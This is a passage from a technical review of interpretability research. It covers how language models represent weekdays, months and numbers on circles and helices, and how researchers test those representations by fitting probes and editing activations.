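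Σ (f(z) − wᵀx − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ ∫ f″(z)² dz

The function f is a flexible spline, and the last term penalises bending. A statistical criterion sets the two penalty strengths from the data. f must have mean 0 and variance 1, which rules out the perfect but useless solution f = 0 and w = 0. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression then predicts the activations from these functions. It gives a direction u for each function, and the curve is u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …. Reading and writing thus come from separate regressions, which avoids the problem with the pseudoinverse.

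Modell applied the probe to Llama 2-7b's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books, using half for fitting and half for testing. The function that the activations predicted best was close to the release year, and further functions separated the decades. The method needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions, perhaps tens of thousands for a large model, or a PCA beforehand to reduce the number of dimensions.

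### Comparing shapes

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, treat the choice of shape as a contest between hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule for how far apart two values should be. If the values run from 0 to 1 and two of them differ by δ, the rule for a line is δ. The rule for a circle is 2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)), the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. For clusters, any two different values are 1 apart. With Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6/7, the rules give:

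| Pair | Circle | Line | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.87 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Monday and Thursday | 1.95 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Monday and Sunday | 0.87 | 0.86 | 1 |

Supervised multidimensional scaling (SMDS) finds the linear map W, here to three dimensions, that brings the distances between activations closest to the ideal ones:

loss = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

The score, called stress, is computed on activations held out of the fit. It is the sum of squared differences between actual and ideal distances, divided by the sum of squared ideal distances, so 0 is a perfect fit. On a circle, the coordinate of an activation x is the angle of Wx around the centre, measured from a value whose position is known. An inverse of W maps changes in the three dimensions back into activation space. Tiblias and colleagues used this inverse to add noise to the subspace.

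Several shapes often score almost equally well. To separate them, Tiblias and colleagues repeated a tenfold cross-validation five times and then resampled the data 500 times. SMDS can rank only the shapes that a researcher proposes. Even when one shape clearly scores best, the task may not require the values to be arranged that way. For example, a circle usually scored best on prompts about which of three people took a bus first, although a line would be enough to find the earliest date in a year.

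Linear field probes don't assume a shape in advance. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from normal distributions with nine different means, from 300 to 700. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one match the distribution. They trained a classifier on the model's activations, with a separate weight vector for each mean, and its accuracy on test data rose from 0.87 in the first layer to 0.99 in the last. The labels only need to identify each activation's class, and the order of the classes emerges in the weight vectors, where vectors for neighbouring means point in similar directions. Interpolating between the vectors for 300 and 400 gives a good approximation to the one for 350. A probe that separates 300 from 350 transfers to nearby pairs but not to distant ones, as expected if each probe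 covers a short stretch of a curve.

The classifier outputs the mean with the highest score. It can't directly map a mean back to a point in activation space, because its weight vectors are directions that distinguish the means and don't trace the positions of the activations. Sarfati and colleagues instead fit a spline to the geometry of the weight vectors, use it to choose weighted sums of those vectors, and add these sums to an activation.

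### Circles that come from the probe

The circular probe is fitted to a circular target, so it may produce a circle from data that have none. After centring, the seven weekday averages have six degrees of freedom, and a regression on five components has five weights per coordinate to fit them. Even if the averages were positioned randomly, the best linear map would recover five sixths of the target circle's variance on average. For twelve months the figure is five elevenths, or 45%. A neat ring of weekdays in the probe's output is therefore weak evidence that the activations themselves form a circle. With six components, the probe could place the averages on a perfect circle in any order.

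*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes a similar point about image models. A linear probe can recover the factors behind an image from a rich enough set of features, even random ones. The probe can therefore be highly accurate whether the representation is organised mainly around those factors or they lie inside a much larger curved structure.

A ring found without labels is better evidence than one fitted with them. Using PCA, which doesn't use the day labels, Engels and colleagues found circles in the first two components at many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

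Engels and colleagues also found circles with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Rebuilding a whole circle from two directions would require using both at nearly every point, which the training penalises. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, and neighbouring ones are similar. They grouped the dictionary directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and ran PCA on the result. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a statistical test for features that don't split into simpler ones. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components, because the first measures intensity and makes the whole shape a cone. In Mistral 7B, a circular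 probe fitted inside such a plane at layer 8 still worked for interventions at layer 6, where an ordinary probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

### The wrong token or layer

A fit can also miss a circle because the labels don't match the variable represented at the chosen token. In the 49 weekday prompts, each starting day occurs once with every answer. If a researcher averages activations at the last token by starting day, the contributions of the seven answers cancel, and the circle of answers shrinks to a point. Averaging by answer at the day's token fails for the same reason.

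The shape can also change with the token and the question. In Tiblias and colleagues' prompts, the same dates form a circle at the last token when the question is who came first, but form clusters when the question is who was born in spring. The structure is clearest at the date's own token in early layers and becomes noisier as it spreads to later tokens, so a curve fitted at one token may not be valid at another.

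### Held-out, shuffled and intermediate values

To test whether a fitted curve holds for new values, researchers have to leave some values out of the fit, because new prompts containing values already used in the fit only test robustness to noise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and used the remaining 20% in interventions, where the helix still did better than a PCA baseline.

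They also assigned the numbers to the activations in random order and fitted the helix again. The shuffled helix had no causal effect, though it should have worked too if the nine functions were flexible enough to store any arrangement. Shuffling also raises the stress in SMDS. In a test on Llama-3.2-3B, Tiblias and colleagues labelled each activation with both the duration and the starting day of an event and fitted a flat surface. The negative logarithm of the stress, for which higher is better, was 2.17 with the true labels and 0.47 with random ones. For weekdays, a researcher could fit every possible order and see where the true one ranks, because seven days have only 360 circular orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, which the probe can absorb.

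A continuous curve should also cover values between those used in the fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to all numbers below 100 except those ending in 3, then projected the held-out numbers into the same space. Each landed roughly where expected, with 93 between 89 and 95.

Days have no such intermediate tokens, and their activations usually cluster at the corners of a heptagon. Engels and colleagues therefore used phrases such as "very late on Monday". They computed the first two principal components of the activations for the plain day names in layer 30 of Mistral 7B, then projected the phrases' activations onto that plane. The "very late" version of each day lay closer to the next day, and the "very early" version lay closer to the previous one. They fitted the plane without the phrases, so the fit can't explain these positions.

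This result shows that the model can place activations between the days, but a projection can't show whether later layers use those positions. Even a clear circle can be misleading. Feucht and colleagues found one for the months in Llama-3.1-8B, although the model adds months using periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

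## Changing the day or month by setting its position on a circle

Engels and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) ran the first causal test of a circular concept in a language model. They fitted a circle to the activations at the day's token, moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match.

### The prompts and the models' own mistakes

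Each prompt opens with a short cue, as in "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" or "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". The weekday problems are the 49 prompts used to fit the circle, and the 144 month problems pair each of the twelve months with offsets of one to twelve. An answer counts as correct if the right day has the highest logit among the seven days, even if some other word has a higher logit.

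| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |
| Expected from guessing | 7 of 49 | 12 of 144 |

GPT-2 has clear circles for days and months but can't do the arithmetic task for either, so the interventions used only Llama and Mistral. Even these two models fail when the same kind of problem is written as plain modular arithmetic, such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

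Mistral gets every weekday problem with an offset of seven wrong, and in 13 of its 18 errors it answers with the day just before the right one. Llama answers "Tuesday" or "Thursday" in 18 of its 20 errors. These mistakes limit what an intervention can achieve, because even a perfect edit can only make the model answer as it does when the prompt contains the new day, and that answer may be wrong.

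### Writing Friday over Tuesday

Mistral correctly answers "Thursday" to "Two days from Tuesday is". Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees on the circle and Friday is at 205.7, so changing Tuesday to Friday means rotating the position by 154.3 degrees. If the later layers use this position, the answer should become "Sunday", two days after Friday.

The edit uses the circular probe's formula for writing a day:

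new activation = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

α′ is the number of the new day (4 for Friday), so circle(α′) is the point (−0.90, −0.43). As before, x̄ is the mean activation over the prompts, W holds the five principal components, and P is the probe.

The edit discards the original Tuesday activation and builds a new one from the mean and the label "Friday". The new activation differs from the mean only within one plane, so the edit mean-ablates the other 4,094 dimensions.

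Llama would fail this example for a reason unrelated to the circle. It answers "Wednesday" even to the unedited prompt "Two days from Friday is", so we have no reason to expect "Sunday" after the edit.

Engels and colleagues changed the starting day or month in every prompt to each of the others, keeping the offset fixed. This gave 294 edits for weekdays and 1,584 for months at each layer. They measured the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, here "Thursday" minus "Sunday". A negative value means the new answer now has the higher logit.

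### Comparison with patching

At the same token and layer, they also tried three other replacements:

- the whole activation from a real prompt with the new day, which serves as a practical upper bound
- only the five principal components from that prompt, leaving the rest of the original activation in place
- the mean activation, which removes the old day without supplying a new one.

In early layers, setting the position on the circle had almost the same effect as patching the whole activation, and usually a larger effect than patching the five components. The evidence was strongest for weekdays.

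The circle edit can outperform patching all five components, even though its plane lies inside them, probably because it averages away any traces of Tuesday outside the five components, whereas patching leaves those traces intact. Since the two methods differ both in the subspace they edit and in how they treat everything outside the five components, the comparison can't show that the circle is better than the five components.

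The comparison with the whole activation is more informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained to change a model's answer often have a larger effect than the whole activation, but the circle's effect stays just below the whole activation's. Engels and colleagues also chose their plane using only the activations and the day labels, so nothing in the fit favored the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

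The error bars are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if all 294 weekday results were independent. For a given offset, every edit that changes the day to Friday writes the same activation, whichever of the six other days the prompt originally named. After an edit in an early layer, those six runs are nearly identical, although each run's logit difference uses a different original answer.

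The effect drops off at layers 15 to 17. To find out why, Engels and colleagues patched the attention and MLP outputs separately at each layer and token, using 40 pairs of prompts. They found that a few attention heads copy the day to the last token in these layers, so editing the day at its original token in later layers has little effect. MLPs at the last token then produce the answer around layers 20 to 25.

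The answer doesn't form an obvious circle in the leading principal components there, but a clear circle appears in layer 25 of Mistral after a regression removes the separate contributions of the starting day and the offset. Engels and colleagues thought this suggested that the model might add angles, but Feucht and colleagues later found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum in a different way.

### Moving the point off the circle

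If the angle alone determines the day, moving the point towards or away from the centre shouldn't change the answer. To test this, Engels and colleagues replaced circle(α′) with (r cos θ, r sin θ) in layer 5 of Mistral. They varied the radius r from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and the angle θ in steps of 3.6 degrees, and recorded the day with the highest logit at each of roughly 2,000 positions. They repeated this for several offsets. The answer followed the angle, even far from the circle.

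This rules out a model that reads only one coordinate, since such a model couldn't distinguish days with the same value of that coordinate. But it doesn't show that the model treats the angle as continuous. If the later layers responded to whichever of seven stored points was nearest, the sweep would give the same picture, because the regions nearest to seven evenly spaced points on a circle are seven equal slices.

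Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tried to distinguish these two possibilities. They fitted a spline through the seven weekday averages in layer 2 and moved along it in equal steps. The output barely changed near each day's average and changed rapidly between days. They also measured how strongly an activation near the end of the network responds to a small push along the curve. The response between days was 3.7 times as large as the response at the days themselves in Llama-3.1-8B, 6.7 times as large in Mistral, and 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 XL.

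In Llama and Mistral, the insensitive regions extend inwards and outwards from each day like spokes, which fits the sweep over radius and angle. Gupta and colleagues interpret them as seven discrete states arranged in a circle. They caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations that a model produces on ordinary text.

They also followed up the finding that "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday. Clock times shifted the weekday's angle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

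For a causal test, they used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally long step in a different direction moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. That direction was the average difference between "late" and "early", minus the part that runs along the curve. The model represents the time of day at that token, but its predictions don't depend on the small shift around the circle.

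The radius may carry information that Engels and colleagues couldn't detect in their sweep, because they recorded only the top answer. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, the activations moved towards the centre, and the average radius fell by 21 to 27%. Their angles stayed close to that of one of the two days instead of moving between them. The radius therefore tracks uncertainty, although Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether changing it makes the model less certain.

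### Using a plane found by a sparse autoencoder

A probe fitted to 49 prompts may depend on quirks of those prompts. Engels and colleagues therefore repeated the weekday intervention in a plane found in layer 8 of Mistral by a sparse autoencoder trained on more than a billion tokens of general text. They still needed the day labels to fit the circle within this plane, but they no longer used the weekday prompts to choose the plane.

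| Layer edited | Probe in the autoencoder's plane | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −2.01 | −2.58 |
| 6 | −2.32 | 0.029 |

Both probes come from layer 8, and the values are average logit differences. In layer 8 the ordinary probe does slightly better. Its difference of −2.58 corresponds to typical odds of about 13 to 1 for the new answer over the old, while the −2.01 for the autoencoder's plane corresponds to between 7 and 8 to 1. In layer 6 the ordinary probe leaves the two answers about equally likely, as one would expect if the edit deleted the old day without supplying the new one, but the autoencoder's plane still gives odds of about 10 to 1.

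Engels and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may have found a "truer" feature, or at least a more robust one. The ordinary probe can use anything in its five components that distinguishes the days in layer 8, and some of that may differ in layer 6. The evidence comes from a single plane in one model.

### Replications with weekdays, months and clock times

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) reused the weekday and month prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. They added 144 clock problems of the form "Two hours from three o'clock is". Llama solved 95% of these, Mistral 80% and Qwen 76%.

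To change Tuesday to Friday, they added the average activation at "Friday" minus the average at "Tuesday" and left the rest of the activation in place. This edit didn't use a circle. They measured how far the preference moved towards the new answer, so positive numbers mean success, whereas negative numbers mean success in Engels and colleagues' work.

In all three tasks, editing the starting value worked best in earlier layers and editing the last token worked best in later ones. In the months task, this switch happened about two thirds of the way through the network. Editing the offset word also worked in early layers, so the early effect doesn't require the edited word to be a month like the answer.

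Gupta and colleagues made a similar edit in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" They counted correct answers, which are easier to interpret than an average logit difference. Editing the weekday's token gave the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. Editing the token just before the answer never worked until layer 18, but its success rate reached 83% by layer 31.

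Haim and McNamee also tried replacing only the direction of an activation with the target's average direction, keeping the activation's original length. This worked at the last token in late layers but was largely ineffective at the starting day or month. The failure doesn't contradict the sweep, because the direction of a whole activation is different from an angle around the weekday circle. But it is hard to explain, because the edited activation should be close to the target's average unless the lengths vary a lot, and Engels and colleagues successfully wrote something similar into activations.

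### What mean ablation leaves open

Engels and colleagues averaged out everything except the circle because other parts of the activation might also encode the day, in what they call "backup" circuits, and interfere with the new value. But this choice limits what the experiment can show.

The experiment shows that the circle is sufficient to set the answer when the token carries no other information about the day, but not how much the model relies on the circle when processing an ordinary prompt. If Mistral also stored the day as seven unrelated labels in other dimensions, and its later layers used both the labels and the circle, mean ablation would erase the labels and leave only the circle, so the edit would work just as well.

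*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that after any successful patch, other pathways may be equally sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a small circuit that recognises "Nobel Peace", where tests of sufficiency and necessity identify different components. Restoring one neuron's output is enough to restore the behaviour, but an attention head and the embeddings of both words are also necessary.

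The edits differ in what they leave at the day's token:

| Edit | Position on the circle | Other traces of the day | Other information from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a point on the circle | New day | Averaged out | Averaged out |
| Patch five components | New day | New inside the five, old outside | Unchanged |
| Patch the whole activation | New day | New day | Unchanged |
| Write the mean activation | Averaged out | Averaged out | Averaged out |
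| Add a difference of averages | New day | New day | Unchanged |

Adding a difference of averages shows that the edit can work without mean ablation. However, it doesn't isolate the circle, because it changes all the information about the day that appears in the averages, and the differences among seven days' averages can span up to six dimensions.

Two other edits would be more informative. The first would set the position on the circle to Friday and leave all other traces of Tuesday in place. If the answer still became "Sunday", the circle would have more influence on the answer than those traces. The second would replace only the position on the circle with its average. If the answer stayed "Thursday", the model would have another usable copy of the day.

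In an appendix, Engels and colleagues describe a criterion based on the first of these edits. A subspace is a "representation space" if copying the activation's component in that subspace from any source prompt to any other prompt, with everything else left in place, always produces the source prompt's output. They considered this as part of an alternative definition of a feature but preferred a statistical one that doesn't require a particular set of prompts. Their circle intervention doesn't test the criterion because it also changes the rest of the activation.

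The closest evidence on whether a model ordinarily uses such a subspace comes from Tiblias and colleagues, who studied the subspace they found for dates and times of day in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They added random noise to this subspace in the first layer, at the last token of the date or time. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect.

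The model therefore depends on information in that subspace when the rest of the activation is intact. But noise would also harm a model that stored separate labels in those dimensions, so the result doesn't show that the circular arrangement matters. The effect was weaker in later layers, possibly because the information had already spread to other tokens.

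## Changing a number by rotating its periodic components

A day of the week is a point on one circle, so a researcher can change it by setting a single angle. A number on a generalized helix has a position on several circles and a linear coordinate. To change the number completely, a researcher has to rotate its position on each circle by the right amount and shift the linear coordinate to match.

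### Moving 37 to 42

On a circle of period T, the number a has an angle of 360a/T degrees. Adding Δ to the number gives

360(a + Δ)/T = 360a/T + 360Δ/T

so the point turns by 360Δ/T degrees, whatever number it starts from. The linear coordinate simply rises by Δ. If φ is the size of the turn, the point (x, y) moves to (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ).

Changing 37 to 42 means adding 5:

| Period | Angle of 37 | Turn | Angle of 42 |
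|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 900°, the same as 180° | 0° |
| 5 | 144° | 360°, the same as 0° | 144° |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° |
| 100 | 133.2° | 18° | 151.2° |

Changing 37 to 42 doesn't change the position on the period-5 circle, because both numbers leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. To make the edit, a researcher subtracts the nine coordinates of 37 from those of 42, multiplies the difference by the fitted matrix C, and adds the product to the activation. The part of the activation that the helix doesn't describe stays the same.

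An angle on the period-10 circle gives only the last digit of a number, so 72 degrees fits 2, 12, 22 and so on up to 92. Adding the circles for periods 2 and 5 doesn't narrow this down, since the last digit already determines the remainders for both periods. The period-100 circle gives each number from 0 to 99 its own angle, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees on the period-10 circle, so a small error in the angle changes the number. A model can combine the circles, using the long period for the approximate size and the short ones for the last digit.

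What should happen if a researcher turns only some of the circles? Suppose the later layers score each candidate answer n by

score(n) = Σ cos(360n/T − θ_T)

where θ_T is the activation's current angle on the circle of period T and the sum runs over the four periods. A candidate that matches every circle scores 4. Starting from 37, the edits for "add 5" then favour these answers:

| Circles turned | Best candidates | Score |
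|---|---|---|
| All four | 42 | 4.00 |
| Period 2 only | 36 and 38 | 3.12 |
| Period 10 only | 33 and 41 | 3.09 |
| Periods 2 and 10 | 32 and 42 | 3.95 |
| Period 100 only | 37 and 47 | 3.95 |

Rotating the period-2 circle alone changes the parity and gives an even neighbour of 37. Rotating the period-10 circle alone doesn't produce an answer ending in 2, because the period-2 circle still encodes an odd number, and the numbers that best fit both circles end in 1 or 3. Rotating both makes the last digit 2, but 32 and 42 are equally far from 37, so the answer could be either. A real model may weight the circles differently and also use the linear coordinate, so the table shows what to look for rather than predicting exact answers.

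### Circles in networks trained to add

The cosine score comes from work on very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network placed each number on a handful of circles, five of which mattered to the answer. It combined the two inputs through the identities

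cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

where w is the angle for one unit on a given circle. These are the formulas for turning a point, with the second number setting the size of the turn. The network then scored each candidate c by a weighted sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five circles, which accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a similar result for other small models trained on modular arithmetic, where five Fourier components are both sufficient and necessary.

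In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the Clock algorithm. It has to multiply the coordinates of the two inputs, which attention makes possible. They found that networks with fixed attention instead averaged the two points, a method they called the Pizza algorithm. The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. An MLP can recover the sum from this midpoint without multiplication, using a function close to an absolute value.

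The Pizza algorithm fails when the inputs are on opposite sides of a circle. At period 10, the midpoint of 3 and 8 and the midpoint of 4 and 9 are both the centre, although the sums are 11 and 13. Using several circles fixes most of these failures. A Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle left in its embeddings, and 91.4% with three.

Both algorithms start from the same circles. Rotating one input to a new number on every circle gives the new sum under either algorithm, so a successful edit shows that the network uses the circles but not how it combines them. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by checking whether the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between the inputs, as it does in the Pizza algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the distinction as less important, describing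 both kinds of network as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for the same structure in a pretrained language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add two numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.74% accuracy, and found strong components with periods near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They then filtered frequencies out of the attention and MLP outputs. Removing short-period components from the MLPs, or long-period components from attention, did not hurt performance. They concluded that the MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and that attention mainly computes its remainders. Filtering can show that the model needs a component, but it removes the component rather than rotating it to a new phase.

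A strong periodic component in the activations doesn't guarantee that rotating it is meaningful. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM had a stronger period-10 component than a transformer trained on the same data, but a linear probe could recover the last digit only from the transformer. This was because other variation between numbers obscured the periodic component in the LSTM.

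Fu and colleagues intervened on the training data, while others edit activations. When they replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random, preserving how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. They also trained models on addition in other bases. In base 15, remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 were readable, which suggests that the periods learned from addition depend on how the numbers are written.

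### Patching a fitted helix into GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether language models not fine-tuned for arithmetic use such circles. They gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, whose MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

Suppose the model is processing "12 + 25" and the researcher wants it to compute 37 + 25. The patch overwrites the activation at "12" with the fitted helix's prediction for 37. This rotates each circular component by its angle for adding 25 (the difference between 37 and 12), shifts the linear coordinate to its value for 37, and discards everything else in the original activation. The researcher then measures how much the patch raises the logit of the new answer, here "62", averaged over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly.

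For comparison, Kantamneni and Tegmark tried four other patches: the real activation for the new number, its first nine principal components, a fit with the circles but no linear term, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives each patch's largest effect at any layer of GPT-J. In the other tasks, // means division with the remainder dropped.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
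|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a // 5 | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the whole activation's effect, and removing the linear term reduces this only slightly. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix but less than half its effect, so the advantage comes from the periodic functions. In Pythia, the best single period was 100, the best pair was 10 and 100, and the best three were 5, 10 and 100. These choices are consistent with the ambiguity of single circles, which can't distinguish numbers that differ by a multiple of the period.

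These figures have two limitations. They measure how far the right answer's logit rises but not how other answers' logits change, so they don't show how often the model's output changes to the new sum. Each figure is also a maximum over layers, and different patches may reach their maximum at different layers.

The principal components do better than the helix for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0. The equation is the most revealing case because the model only has to repeat a, yet the helix has just 68% of the whole activation's effect. In division, a plain polynomial does as well as the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J may represent numbers with structure that the helix leaves out. For a mod 2, the helix and the circles slightly exceed the whole activation's effect, but Tanyel and Ayvaz advise against counting this kind of excess as evidence.

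Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix dimensions and left the rest of the activation in place. This hurt addition about as much as removing the entire activation, so the rest of the activation is unlikely to contain a usable copy of the number. The published weekday experiments lack such a test. However, the removal tests only whether the subspace matters, not whether the shape inside it does. The same limitation applies to the noise that Tiblias and colleagues added to their date subspace.

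### The clock algorithm and its missing step

If GPT-J adds by rotating a number's periodic components, a helix for the sum should appear at the last token, where the model produces its answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the last token's activations with the nine coordinates of a + b and patched in the result. At some layers this worked better than patching in 27 principal components of the real activation. They also found helices for the sum in the other two models, although the effect was weaker in Llama.

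By patching individual components of GPT-J, they arrived at this account of the computation:

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into logits.

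The division between the last two steps is based on how each MLP affects the output. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble the helix for the sum, and most of their influence passes through later components. From layer 19 on, the MLP outputs resemble the helix less, and more of their influence goes directly to the logits. The computation is fairly concentrated, with 20 attention heads producing 84% of the effect of all 448 and 11 MLPs producing 95% of the effect of all 28.

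Kantamneni and Tegmark then took the 4,587 MLP neurons with the greatest estimated influence, about 1% of the total, and modelled each one's input as a sum of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b. Patching in these modelled inputs gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones, with all other neurons mean-ablated in both cases.

The third step is central to the clock algorithm, but nobody has observed it directly in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suppose that the model uses the trigonometric identities, but they say they could not isolate this computation. A helix for a + b at the last token doesn't prove that the model uses them, because the Pizza algorithm also ends with the sum on a circle, and a model that found the sum by another method could still store the result in its usual format for numbers. They think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms, perhaps because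 of its gated MLPs, in which one set of values multiplies another.

GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with it reading the answer from circles. When it gives a wrong number, that number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. In the cosine score above, 32 and 52 likewise score highest after 42, at 3.81 out of 4. The answers that were 10 too low were no more likely than other errors to come from sums that needed a carry, which is evidence against a failure to carry as the cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead trace the mistakes to the final conversion into logits, which most often have a period of 10.

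They also suggest that a model might use circles because addition along a number line, though seemingly simpler, is less accurate. They fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For answers below 100, this method got fewer than 20% of the sums right, while GPT-J itself solved more than 80%.

### Edits to single digits and phases

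The helix patch changes every period at once. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, edited one circle at a time in Llama 3 8B. They trained a separate circular probe for each of the units, tens and hundreds digits, with an increase of 1 in a digit corresponding to a 36-degree rotation on its circle. They then gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one circle by 180 degrees in layer 3. This should change that digit by 5 without a carry, so rotating the tens circle for 375 should produce 325.

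| Digit edited | Exactly the intended number | Close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

"Close" includes answers in which the edited digit is off by one. The cosine example predicts these near misses for the units digit, because adding 5 changes the parity and the edit may leave the period-2 component unchanged. Parity can't be the whole explanation, since the exact rates are no better for the tens and hundreds digits, where the edit doesn't change the number's parity.

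The exact rates are low, but far above the 0.1% expected from inserting a random number and well above the rate for a linear edit, which hit its target less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva adapted the linear baseline from *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024), where a push along a number direction counts as successful if the output increases by any amount.

The circular edit needed a large scaling factor, however. Levy and Geva multiplied the reversed component by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, to try to outweigh any other representation of the same digit. The edited activation was therefore probably far off-manifold.

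Digits can also be edited without circles. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies groups of neurons for separate digit positions, and intervening on one group changes its digit of the answer while leaving the others largely unaffected. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) addresses carries, which rotating one digit's circle leaves out, by steering along a straight "carry" direction. In four examples, the push needed to flip the output digit follows the order of the examples' positions along that direction. A digit that was barely wrong needed a push of about −0.1, and a stable one needed about −0.5.

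More recent work sets phases without replacing the rest of the activation, and the results differ sharply between models. Feucht and colleagues set the phases in Llama-3.1-8B using probes trained on sums, and the same edits also changed its answers about months. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) made the intended number Llama's top prediction in 52% of phase edits. In Gemma4-12B-it, the same method's success rate stayed near chance (about 5%) at every layer and token position they tried, even though the model's answers form a clear circle by last digit.

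*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) reports a similar negative result for six open models counting identical items. A linear readout could recover the count's period-10 phase at the final token of the last layer examined. Rotating that phase by the angle for adding 1 to 9 changed the answer in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, and never to the expected number. Rotating in a random plane was just as effective.

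This edit may have come too late to change the answer. Replacing the whole activation at the same layer and token always transferred the other prompt's answer, judged by its first token. In five of the six models, replacing only the part along the unembedding vectors of the answer tokens was enough. Apparently, the models had by then converted the count into a form ready for output and no longer used the phase, although it was still readable.

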